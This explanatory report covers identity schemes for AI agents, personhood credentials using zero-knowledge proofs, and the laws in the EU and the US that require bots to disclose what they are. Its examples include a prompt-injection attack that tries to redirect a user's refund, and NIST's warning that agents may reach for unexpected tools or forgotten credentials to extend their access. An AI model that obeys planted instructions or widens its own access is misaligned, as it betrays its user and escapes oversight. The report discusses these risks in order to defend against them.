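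Payment networks can vet agents on a shop's behalf. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, both announced in 2025, the network approves agents before they buy anything. Visa's scheme uses signed web requests of the kind described above, while Mastercard's gives the agent a token to use in place of the customer's card number. Card networks already have procedures for disputed payments, so a shop has somewhere to take a complaint. Neither scheme helps a restaurant that takes bookings without a deposit, because the booking involves no payment.

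| Scheme | What the other party can check | Who vouches for the agent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A key listed at a given address signed the request | Its operator | IETF working-group draft, September 2026 |
| Signature Agent Card | The operator's description of its bot | Its operator | Proposed draft, June 2026 |
| OAuth delegation | A user gave this agent this permission | The service that holds the user's account | OAuth 2.0 in wide use; version 2.1 still a draft in February 2026 |
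| IDs for AI systems | Which session acted, and whom to contact | Its operator | Research proposal, 2024 |
| Payment networks' schemes | The network has approved the agent | The card network | Announced in 2025 |

### NIST's project

In February 2026 NIST asked the public how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) wrote the concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstration systems from commercial products. They asked whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, and how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action. They also asked how to limit an agent's access to what it needs when nobody can predict those needs, and how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection. Their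 candidate standards included OAuth; OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth; the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools; and SPIFFE, which issues identities to programs running in a company's own systems.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses by the April deadline (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The centre has since published a summary of them on a new online hub and now takes comments continuously (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*; "SI", for super intelligence, has replaced "AI" there). The August post, which drew on the responses, reported that organisations often give agents long-lived keys and leave these in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity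 Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) followed in October. The demonstration project was still being planned in November.

The first phase will not cover a customer's assistant contacting a shop, because the concept paper limits it to agents that an organisation controls and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. That order makes sense, since a company can already issue credentials to its own agents but doesn't control a customer's. The August post acknowledges that companies may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, is in the early stages of looking at authenticators that bind an agent to its user.

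The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that the US government also has no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents across its agencies.

### Proving that a real person is behind an account

A poll or a free trial raises a different problem. The organisers want each account to belong to a different person, but they don't need to know who operates a bot.

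*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential with two properties. An issuer gives each person at most one, and nobody can link a person's uses of it at different services. These properties conflict if the issuer uses ordinary signatures. If it signs one certificate for each person to show everywhere, the certificate can be used to track that person across services. If it signs a new certificate for each service instead, it has to record which services each person has joined to stop people from collecting several certificates for the same service.

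A zero-knowledge proof resolves this conflict. It convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. One such system works as follows, where H is a one-way function that turns any input into a fingerprint:

1. The person's phone picks a long random secret s and sends the issuer only H(s).
2. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who has not enrolled before, and adds H(s) to a public list.
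3. When the person joins a forum, the phone computes a tag, T = H(s, forum).
4. The phone sends T with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret whose fingerprint is on the list, and that T comes from the same secret and the forum's name.
5. The forum checks the proof and refuses the application if it already has an account with the tag T.

A person always gets the same tag at the forum, so they can't open a second account, and a ban is permanent. They get a different tag at another service. Without s, neither the services nor the issuer can link the two tags or match them to an entry on the list.

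The secret has to be random. If phones computed it from a passport number, an issuer with everyone's passport numbers could compute everyone's tags and identify the people behind them. But a person who loses their phone also loses the secret, and a replacement credential produces new tags, which let them open a second account on every service. Issuers therefore have to limit replacements, which hurts people who really do keep losing their phones.

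The limit of one per person applies to each issuer separately, so a forum that accepts five issuers may have five accounts for one person. The cryptography hides only the credential, so someone who gives two services the same email address still links the accounts.

### Government papers and iris scans

A government can issue personhood credentials using records it already has. An official compares each applicant with one passport or register entry. People without official proof of identity, roughly 850 million by a World Bank estimate, can't enrol. Others have papers but also have good reason to avoid asking their government for anything.

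World ID does not require identity documents. It is run by Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People look into a device called the Orb, which photographs their irises and converts the pattern into a code. The system compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled, and a person whose code is new receives a credential that uses zero-knowledge proofs.

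Comparing everyone with everyone else becomes harder as a scheme grows. If the system wrongly matches two different people with probability f, and N people have already enrolled, a newcomer's chance of a wrongful refusal is

1 − (1 − f)^N

With a false-match rate of one in a billion and 10 million people enrolled, a system wrongly refuses 1% of newcomers. With a billion enrolled, it wrongly refuses 63%. Keeping the figure at 1% for a billion people would require a false-match rate of one in 100 billion. Iris patterns suit this task better than faces because they differ much more between people. India's government ID system, Aadhaar, has more than a billion people enrolled and uses fingerprints and irises to check for duplicates.

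Biometric data, such as an iris scan, also can't be replaced after a leak the way identity papers can. Spain's data protection authority ordered World ID to stop collecting data there in March 2024. In January 2025 Brazil's authority barred it from paying people for scans, because the payment could interfere with free consent. Such payments will probably attract the poorest people first.

### Lent, stolen and misdirected credentials

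A personhood credential can't show that its holder is the one typing. People can lend or sell theirs, or present it and then let a bot continue the chat, just as they can after ticking a CAPTCHA box. Abusing credentials at scale would be more expensive, though. One worker can solve a thousand CAPTCHAs for a few dollars, but each seller of a personhood credential can supply only one account per service. If people will lend theirs for $20, a thousand accounts cost $20,000, and the service can ban each one permanently. That would deter spam and vote-stuffing, but not a scammer who needs one convincing account to take $50,000 from one victim.

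Both kinds of credential can be stolen. Someone who steals a bot's private key can sign as that bot. The operator can delete the key from its list, but sites keep accepting it until they refresh their copies of the list, which takes up to a day in Meunier and Major's example. The protocol gives the operator no way to warn them sooner. A stolen personhood credential is harder to trace, because the unlinkability that protects its owner also prevents the issuer from seeing where the thief has used it.

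An agent can also pass every check while doing something its user never wanted. Suppose Ana's assistant reads a web page with hidden instructions to send her refund to another account, an attack called prompt injection. The assistant's signature is genuine, Ana did approve the return, and the token has not expired. Only the limit on the permission, which allows a refund only to the original card, stops the theft. If Ana had given the assistant her password instead, the credentials would not have stopped the theft.

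Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. NIST warns that an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools to reach its goal, or find forgotten credentials that extend its access. A reader commented under the post that an agent can drift from what its user intended even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Checking each consequential action against the permission, as the shop does with Ana's return, reduces this risk, but no credential can make an agent follow its user's intentions.

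### Who gets left out, and who decides

Web Bot Auth needs no central registry. Anyone with a web domain can publish a key, and a hobbyist's signature is as valid as Google's. But each site decides which bots to admit, and a busy site is likely to approve a few well-known operators and leave the rest to its bot filter. If most sites hand that choice to the same few filtering companies, those companies will in effect decide which assistants people can use. Payment networks would have similar power over agents that shop.

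The web has had similar trouble with certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Browsers trust many of them, and a mistake by any one can give an impostor a certificate for somebody else's site. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises the question of how agent IDs could avoid these problems. Having many issuers of personhood credentials would spread the power to refuse people, but it would also let one person open more accounts. Services have to choose between spreading that power and limiting accounts per person, and those that run polls will probably choose differently from those that run discussion forums.

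The most serious objection to personhood credentials is that they threaten privacy. Today a person can post on many sites without asking anyone's permission. Once it is easy to prove personhood, sites everywhere may require it, and an issuer could silence a critic by refusing or cancelling a credential. A government could also order an issuer to drop the privacy protections and keep records.

Adler and colleagues reply that without such credentials, sites that can't tell people from machines may turn to full identity checks, which reveal far more. They expect this pressure to grow as AI makes it easier to run fake accounts in bulk. The zero-knowledge proof also protects people from the issuer, provided the software works as published. Behavioural tests already track how visitors move and type.

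These replies are convincing about tracking but less convincing about compulsion. Cryptography can hide which sites a person visits, but only competition or law can stop a site from turning away people who have no credential. Several of the paper's authors, including the first two, worked at OpenAI, whose models add to the problem that the credentials would solve. Others came from universities and civil society groups.

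### What a missing signature means

Most honest assistants don't yet sign their requests, and people never do. Meunier and Major write that a server that sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender". This is nearly true, and the calculation below shows when it no longer holds.

Suppose a shop's website has 1,000 visitors, of whom 900 are people, 80 are honest agents and 20 are hostile bots that never sign. The table shows what a missing signature implies as more of the honest agents start to sign.

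| Honest agents that sign | Unsigned visitors that are machines | Unsigned visitors that are hostile | Unsigned machines that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.0% | 20% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 26% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 71% |

The chance that an unsigned visitor is hostile hardly changes as more honest agents sign, because people make up nearly all of the unsigned traffic. Even if 90% of honest agents signed, a shop that rejected all unsigned visitors would turn away 900 people to stop 20 hostile bots. The last column changes a great deal, but it applies only to a visitor the shop already knows is a machine, for example because it obeyed a planted instruction. A missing signature from such a visitor would be a real warning once nearly all honest agents signed, which is far from the case in 2026. Hostile bots can also sign, using newly registered domains.

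A failed signature, a missing signature, and a signature that the server can't check because the key list is offline are three different cases. An outage at one large operator would make all of its agents uncheckable at once, so a site that blocked them would be shutting out the operator's customers because of a technical fault. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an uncheckable signature as one signal among others while adoption is partial. Even a failed signature can have an innocent cause, such as a relay that rewrote part of the request.

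A site can also wait to ask for proof until it needs it. The draft lets a server refuse a particular request and invite the visitor to sign and try again. The shop can tell anyone whether it has the kettle, and ask for proof only when a visitor wants a refund. A person can then sign in as usual, and an assistant can present a token like the one Ana approved.

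## What the law requires a bot to disclose

Credentials like these are voluntary, but disclosure laws require that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. What triggers this duty varies. In the European Union, it applies to AI systems that converse with people. American state laws variously apply when a bot is intended to deceive, when it could mislead a consumer, when someone asks directly whether it is a bot, or when it is a particular product such as a companion chatbot. An operator may therefore have to disclose an honest customer service bot in Paris but not in Los Angeles.

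### European Union: any AI system that converses with people

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system. The duty applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive or is harmed.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but national regulators will probably still use them as a starting point.

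A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A bot's operator may be either or both. A bank that builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name is the provider. A shop that uses a vendor's chatbot unchanged, under the vendor's name, is only a deployer, and the vendor must inform customers. If the shop modifies the chatbot and relaunches it under its own brand, it becomes the provider of a new system.

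A private person who sends an assistant to book a table doesn't have to disclose that it is a machine, because the Act exempts deployers whose use is purely personal. The assistant's provider still has to build that disclosure in. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if people in the EU use what their systems produce, unless that use was incidental or unforeseeable. Releasing a system under a free licence doesn't remove the duty.

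Article 50(1) covers a bot only if it meets four conditions:

- It must be an AI system. Out-of-office replies and quick answers that follow fixed rules are not, so a recorded menu that asks callers to press 1 for billing presumably isn't either.
- Its provider must intend it to interact with people, which means a two-way exchange. One question and one reply are enough, and the machine may start the conversation.
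- The interaction must be direct. An employee who uses an AI tool to help answer customers is still the one talking to them. But a company can't avoid the duty merely by letting staff step in. A person has to review the AI's replies properly and send them as the customer's main contact.
- The other party must be a human being, so exchanges between programs that no person is meant to see are outside the rule.

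The Act also exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human, which would be pointless if the AI had to announce itself. If the developers also use the system for another purpose, it has to disclose that it is an AI in that use.

### What an AI agent has to disclose

An agent's provider often can't predict whom the agent will contact, while a chatbot's provider knows that its users will be people. The European Commission wants such agents designed and instructed to disclose that they are AI wherever they are reasonably likely to reach a person, including someone acting for a company, such as the employee who answers a restaurant's phone.

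The Commission also expects an agent to disclose whom it is acting for. This goes beyond the article, which requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission reasons that somebody must be accountable for what an agent does. A court might still decide that the article doesn't require this disclosure.

It is also unclear whose name the agent should give. When Gemini books a table, it acts for a customer, but Google built it and placed the call, and the opening line names only Google. If an assistant phones six shops to ask about a kettle, its user may not want all six to have their name. At the start of the call, a sensible design would name the company that runs the assistant. It would name the customer only when the business needs to know, such as to hold a booking. The guidelines don't make clear whether that is enough.

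The Commission accepts credentials as a form of disclosure and would like agents to prove their identity where feasible. It suggests using the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an official app that holds a person's or organisation's electronic documents, or a proposed equivalent for businesses. Either wallet could hold an attestation of who an agent is and what it may do. A spoken sentence can also satisfy Article 50(1), but it is much easier to fake than a credential.

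Agents also have to tell their own users that they are AI, at the start of each new interaction and at key steps such as a request for authorisation. The Commission's key steps include those where the agent relies on another AI system's output. If Ana's assistant returns her kettle by dealing with the shop's bot, it should remind her that it is an AI when it reports back.

### When the machine is obvious

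A provider need not tell people they are dealing with a bot if that is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", in the Act's words. The Commission applies this test in two steps. The provider first identifies who is likely to use the system, including people it did not have in mind, and then asks how much an average member of that audience would notice.

Under this test, a coding assistant available only to professional developers needs no notice, and neither does an internal assistant for trained staff or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A helpdesk chatbot does need one, because customers may mistake its replies for a person's. The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". It rules the exception out for systems open to the general public if the audience includes children, older people or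 others who are less likely to recognise a machine, so very few public chatbots qualify.

The Act's wording would allow a looser reading, since someone who installs an app sold as an AI chatbot hardly needs to be told that it is one. The Commission replies that people can know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise the one they are talking to, and Jones and Bergen's Turing tests support this. The strict reading therefore seems right for a company's help chat. For an app sold as AI, the disagreement has little practical effect because adding a label is almost no trouble.

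A second exception, for systems that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime, matters mainly to scam-baiting bots.

### Wording, timing and fines

Providers may choose how to inform people. A chatbot can open with a sentence about what it is, an email can carry a label at the top, and a voice agent can announce "This is an AI-powered assistant". The Commission also lists methods that are not enough on their own:

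- a notice in the terms and conditions
- a machine-readable mark that people can't perceive
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general notice that services on a website use AI
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs"
- on a phone call, a distinctive tone without words

Each person must receive the information by their own first interaction at the latest. On this reading, if a waiter passes the phone to the manager, the agent should announce itself again, which would require it to detect the change of voice.

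One clear notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where people are vulnerable, may grow attached to the system, or run a higher risk of being misled. Its examples of that higher risk are financial, legal and health advice, insurance and complaint handling, so many ordinary service bots may have to repeat the notice. A bot must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests the person is confused. An operator who instructs a bot to deny being a machine, as researchers do for a Turing test, would prevent that disclosure.

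Regulators can fine a company that breaks the disclosure rule up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. National authorities enforce the rule in most cases, but the EU's AI Office does so when one company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, as Google does with Gemini. Any affected person can complain.

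Other duties can apply to the same call. A deployer must tell callers if it uses software to read their emotions, and if its bot uses a clone of a real person's voice, it may have to disclose that the voice is a deep fake. If a subscription service runs on AI, consumer law may require the seller to say so before the customer signs up, even if the AI is obvious in conversation.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

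The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed only one of the duties in Article 50. That duty, in Article 50(2), requires providers to put machine-readable marks in the text, sound and images their systems generate, so that software can identify the content as AI-generated. The law gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Existing chatbots had to comply on 2 August, as new ones did. Since 2 December, every voice agent sold in the EU, old or new, has had to tell listeners that it is an AI and mark its audio so that software can detect it. The marks should make bots that comply easier to detect, but they will help less against scammers, who can choose tools that don't add them.

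### American states: deception, confusion and direct questions

American state laws apply more narrowly. California's SB 1001, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message and so sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable under the law.

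California's SB 1001 applies only when all of its conditions are met. A shop whose bot passes for human but gives accurate information about its products would therefore seem not to break the law, because it deceives nobody about the content. The statute covers automated accounts on websites and apps, so it leaves out ordinary phone calls, but its definition of a bot is broader than the EU's because it includes simple scripts. SB 1001 has no penalty of its own, but California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

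Since September 2025, Maine has barred businesses from using a chatbot or other computer technology in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a person, unless the business gives clear notice. The rule applies whether or not the business intends to mislead, and a more convincing bot is more likely to need the notice. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each intentional violation. New Jersey also has a rule for bots in commercial contacts.

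Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, came closest to the European rule. It required businesses to tell consumers they were interacting with an AI system unless this was obvious to a reasonable person. The legislature delayed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and state officials then worked on a narrower replacement. Operators should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

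Under a 2024 Utah law, amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must say so if the customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. People in regulated occupations, such as medicine, must disclose it without being asked in high-risk conversations, which are those that collect sensitive information and give personal advice that someone may use to make an important decision. A bot that identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout protects its operator from penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

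A duty to disclose if asked, like Utah's, protects only people who already have doubts. Even the judges in Jones and Bergen's study, whose task was to spot a machine, seldom asked whether they were talking to one. Utah's rule does have one clear benefit, because an honest operator can't let a bot claim to be human when asked.

California's AB 410, introduced in 2025, proposed going further by requiring a bot to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully when asked, whatever its operator's intentions. Operators with users in California should check whether that bill or a later one, AB 1609, has changed the state's rules.

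### Companion chatbots

Some states regulate companion chatbots, which keep up a personal relationship with the user. These laws require reminders that the chatbot is a machine, mainly because users who knew this at first may lose sight of it over months of conversation.

New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions unprompted and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human. This opening notice need not be given more than once a day, but in a long session the operator must repeat it at least every three hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

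California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would take it for a human. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors that it is AI, and by default must remind them every three hours and suggest a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

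Washington's HB 2225 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours, or every hour for minors. Violations carry penalties under the state's consumer protection law. The New York and California laws exempt bots that only provide customer service, so they pose little legal risk to an ordinary shop.

### Federal attempts to override the states

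Companies that operate nationwide would prefer one rule, and the federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

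An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so a state's disclosure duties bind operators until Congress, a court or an agency acting within its powers displaces them. A standard for AI models might also leave much of state law in place, since rules on what a developer publishes about its model are quite different from rules on what a shop's bot tells a customer.

### Telephone calls in the United States

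The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a federal law from 1991, restricts phone calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices, including cloned ones, count as artificial under the law. A month earlier, thousands of voters in New Hampshire had received a call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to suggest that they save their votes for the general election.

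The ruling made consent the main requirement. A caller needs the recipient's consent before making a non-emergency call with an AI voice to a mobile phone. Advertising calls with an AI voice need written consent, whether they go to a mobile phone or a home landline. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

The ruling did not require the caller to reveal that the voice is artificial. A caller must state at the beginning of the message who is responsible for the call, but the FCC acknowledged in a September 2024 Federal Register notice that its rules do not require disclosure of the technology. Under federal telephone law, a pharmacy with a customer's consent can therefore have an AI voice give the pharmacy's name, deliver a reminder and hang up without mentioning AI. Maine law may still require a notice if a call there might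 mislead the customer.

According to the same notice, the TCPA applies only to callers, not to technology that answers calls. It therefore doesn't cover a voice agent that answers a company's service line, even if the agent sounds entirely human.

The kind of number a customer's AI assistant dials can matter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law protects businesses mainly against automated calls to their mobile phones. An assistant needs no consent to phone a restaurant's landline, but an unrequested AI call to a plumber who takes bookings on a mobile looks like a violation. The plumber might have consented by publishing the number for customers, though it is debatable whether that consent covers calls from machines.

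### The disclosure rule that the FCC proposed

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers who use AI-generated technology to say so at the start of each call. They would also have had to mention AI when asking for consent to calls with an artificial voice or to automated texts with AI-generated content. The proposal covered only outgoing calls and texts, to avoid burdening the systems that companies use to answer their phones.

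The FCC asked whether companies with existing consents should have to collect new ones, and whether a special tone or an on-screen icon would work better than words. It also proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities from the consent and identification rules when they use an artificial voice to make a call. Without the exemption, someone who phones a friend using a speech aid risks breaking a law against robocalls, which are automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice.

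Two years later the FCC changed its robocall rules without adopting any of this. *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), circulated in September for a vote at the end of that month, contains no duty to disclose AI, either in its rules or in the further changes on which it invites comment. According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, the FCC released the adopted order on 1 October and its rules took effect on 25 November.

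The order does change how people can refuse calls from machines. Until now, they could withdraw consent in any reasonable way, which would include telling the voice on the line to stop calling. A company may now choose the only ways that count, provided that it discloses them clearly in the call or text. The choices are:

- an automated opt-out during the call, by voice or by pressing a key
- a reply to a text message with one of seven words, such as "stop" or "unsubscribe"
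- a website or phone number for opt-out requests

The FCC adopted this rule partly because companies found it expensive to process unusual requests by hand. If an operator has told a customer to opt out through a website, its AI voice agent may ignore "please don't call me again" during an appointment reminder, even if it recognizes the request. Advertising calls must still offer an opt-out during the call.

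A company may also treat a refusal as applying only to one category of informational call. A customer who stops payment reminders will still get fraud alerts unless they refuse those too. This replaces a stricter rule, due to apply from 31 January 2027, under which one refusal would have ended all such calls from that company. Refusing one advertising call still ends all advertising calls from that company.

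Banks may send fraud alerts by automated call or text without consent. Previously they could use only numbers that the customer had given them. Now they may also use a number from a relative authorised on the account, a number the customer has called from, or one in another financial institution's records. They may send at most three messages about one event over three days. The change should help genuine warnings get through, but people will also receive real bank calls that don't disclose the AI, on numbers they never gave the bank, just as they might from a scammer. Since banks have no federal duty to disclose the AI, customers can't treat a synthetic voice as a sign of fraud, and have to call the bank back on a known number to be sure.

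### Pressure in both directions

Before the November 2026 elections, the Club for Growth, which campaigns for conservative economic policies, asked the FCC to waive the consent rule so that political groups could call mobile phones with artificial or prerecorded voices without prior consent. The group argued that the calls could reach voters in more languages and improve polling, Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that campaigns would use the calls to deceive voters. When comments closed in October, an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order on the request, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

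H.R. 1027, a bill in Congress, would require a disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human and raise some of the penalties for illegal calls. The Congressional Research Service listed it as pending in May 2026.

Higher penalties may achieve little by themselves, because the government seldom collects existing ones. The FCC can't sue to collect them and has to refer cases to the Justice Department. The department actively pursued two of the nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. Many illegal callers are abroad or impossible to find. A disclosure rule for phone calls would therefore mostly bind companies that can be found and sued, which are also the ones most likely to comply.

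### China and South Korea

China regulates both the conversation and the content it produces. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated media, have required providers of dialogue services that imitate a person to label the output conspicuously if it could confuse the public. Further measures, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated content to carry visible or audible labels as well as hidden ones in the file's metadata. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator published draft rules that would require services imitating a human personality to make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and to remind the user to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

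South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users in advance when a service is based on generative AI or on what the act calls high-impact AI, which covers areas such as health care and lending. Violations carry a fine of at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

### Choosing one opening for several jurisdictions

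| Rule | What triggers it | Who owes the duty | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system converses with a person, unless obvious | Provider | By the first interaction, and when asked | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 1001 | Intent to deceive online, to sell or to influence a vote | Whoever uses the bot | No set time; disclosure prevents liability | $2,500 per violation, under another law |
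| Maine | A reasonable consumer may be misled | Business | No set time | $10,000 per intentional violation |
| Utah | A clear question, or high-risk advice in a regulated occupation | Business or professional | When asked, or at the start | $2,500 per violation |
| New York, companions | Any companion conversation | Operator | At the start, then every three hours | $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243, companions | A reasonable person would be misled, or the user is a known minor | Operator | No set time; every three hours for minors | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
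| Washington HB 2225, companions (from 2027) | Any companion conversation | Operator | At the start, then every three hours, or hourly for minors | Set by consumer protection law |
| US telephone law (TCPA) | A call with an artificial voice | Caller | Consent beforehand and identity at the start; no duty to mention AI | $1,500 per call in private suits |
| South Korea | A generative or high-impact AI service | Company | In advance | 30 million won |

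An operator that works in several of these places would meet nearly all the general rules in the table if its bot opened with "I'm an AI assistant calling for" and the company's name, and never denied being a machine. Companion services also need to add reminders, and US calls may need consent. Some people will hang up after hearing this opening, as Meta found when its assistant phoned businesses.

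Once nearly all lawful bots in the EU announce themselves, as the European rule requires, a machine caller that does not is either breaking the law or covered by an exception. As with a missing signature, the lack of an announcement is a warning sign only when the caller is already known to be a machine.

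## Applying disclosure duties when no human may be listening

Disclosure laws protect people. The EU's AI Act refers to "natural persons" (humans, as opposed to companies), California's SB 1001 to a "person", and Maine's law to a "consumer". None gives a machine a right to notice, so an operator who knew that only software was listening could usually omit the notice. California may be an exception because SB 1001 counts companies as persons. A bot that poses as a human seller to a company's purchasing software might therefore be deceiving a person in the legal sense, though this looks untested.

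Operators seldom know whether a person or a machine is listening. In the earlier example of a line with 100 machines among 10,000 callers, a company that dropped the disclosure notice for callers flagged as machines would withhold it from 495 people as well as 90 machines. An operator who can't tell should therefore disclose to everyone. Four cases show how far this rule applies.

### A company's bot answering a customer's agent

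Two programs that exchange stock levels over a data connection are clearly outside Article 50(1), because the European Commission excludes exchanges that no person is meant to see. A chat in which an AI assistant types into the window on a shop's website is probably covered, because the shop built that window for people. The article also concerns how a provider designs a system, so the shop's bot should open with its notice whether a person or an AI assistant is typing.

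The shop's duty to a person who joins later is less clear. Suppose Ana's assistant starts a chat about her kettle and Ana takes over at the third message. She has a right to the notice by her own first interaction, but the bot can't detect that she has taken over. A label that stays on screen throughout the chat solves this.

If Ana only reads the transcript afterwards, the duty probably doesn't cover her, because she never dealt with the shop's bot directly. But in the Commission's examples of indirect contact, the go-between is a human, such as an employee who uses an AI tool to help write replies. It is unsettled whether contact through an AI assistant also counts as indirect.

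The shop has a practical reason to inform the assistant too, though it has no duty to do so. The Commission wants an agent to remind its user that it is an AI when it relies on another AI system's output, and the agent can do that reliably only if it can tell that the output comes from an AI. A machine-readable notice from the shop would help the assistant's provider meet its own duty.

### A customer's agent phoning a small shop

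In the EU, an agent that phones a shop has to tell whoever answers that it is an AI. In the United States, the general bot laws mostly protect customers, but here the customer is the one using the bot. Maine's and Utah's duties fall on businesses, and SB 1001 covers only online contact. Apart from the telephone rules on consent and caller identity, an American customer's assistant seems to have no duty to tell the shop that it is an AI, though Google's Gemini does so anyway.

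Timing the disclosure is harder because Gemini may go through a menu and wait on hold before anyone picks up. An announcement made to the menu informs nobody, so Gemini has to repeat it when an employee answers. If the new voice could be a person or the shop's own voice agent, Gemini should still announce itself, because repeating the disclosure to a machine does no harm.

Some products, such as AI Rudder's CALL-E, let the user change the announcement. A private user in the EU who deletes it breaks no duty under the AI Act, but the provider may be in breach. The Commission expects providers to make sure that people receive the information whoever is using the system. A provider might reply that it supplied the notice and the user removed it, but nobody has settled whether that defence works.

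### A scam-baiting bot that has to stay hidden

A bot that poses as a victim to bait scammers is useless once it discloses that it is a bot. The AI Act exempts systems from its disclosure duty if the law authorises them to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. The most important open question for anyone who wants to run a baiting bot in the EU is whether this exemption covers one run by a private telecoms company.

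In a draft for consultation in May, the European Commission (2026) wrote that the exception could cover "private actors, such as security companies or financial institutions", as long as a law authorised the use. The final text of July mentions only public authorities. The deletion suggests that the Commission reconsidered including private companies, but it did not expressly exclude them, and under the Act the exception depends on whether the law authorises the system, not on who runs it. In a change that helps operators, the final text accepts a law that covers the activity in general, whereas the draft would have required the law to specify the AI system.

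A telecoms company therefore needs a law that authorises it to impersonate victims. According to the Commission, such a law must state the purposes and circumstances of the use and protect third parties. The absence of a ban wouldn't be enough. A duty to block fraudulent calls probably wouldn't be either, since blocking a call is different from impersonating a victim. On the current guidance, a private baiting bot without a specific legal basis probably doesn't qualify. It would be safer to run the bot for the police under investigators' control, which is close to one of the Commission's examples.

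National regulators may read the exception more broadly. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, published by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the exception lets authorised systems conceal their nature to prevent crime, and it doesn't limit this to public bodies. It doesn't discuss private companies, so it leaves open whether the exception covers them.

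The duty to put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio has the same exception for crime detection as the duty to disclose. A scam-baiting voice bot that doesn't qualify must therefore mark its audio as well as announce that it is an AI, and a scammer's software could search for that mark. An exempt system also loses the exemption wherever it does other work. If a bank uses the same bot on a hotline where customers report fraud, the bot must tell those customers that it is an AI.

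The practical risk of a fine may be small. Any affected person can complain, but a scammer who did so would draw attention to the scam. Regulators can also act on their own initiative, though they must consider the seriousness of the breach and its consequences when setting a fine. A bank's lawyers may still not want to rely on a regulator's leniency.

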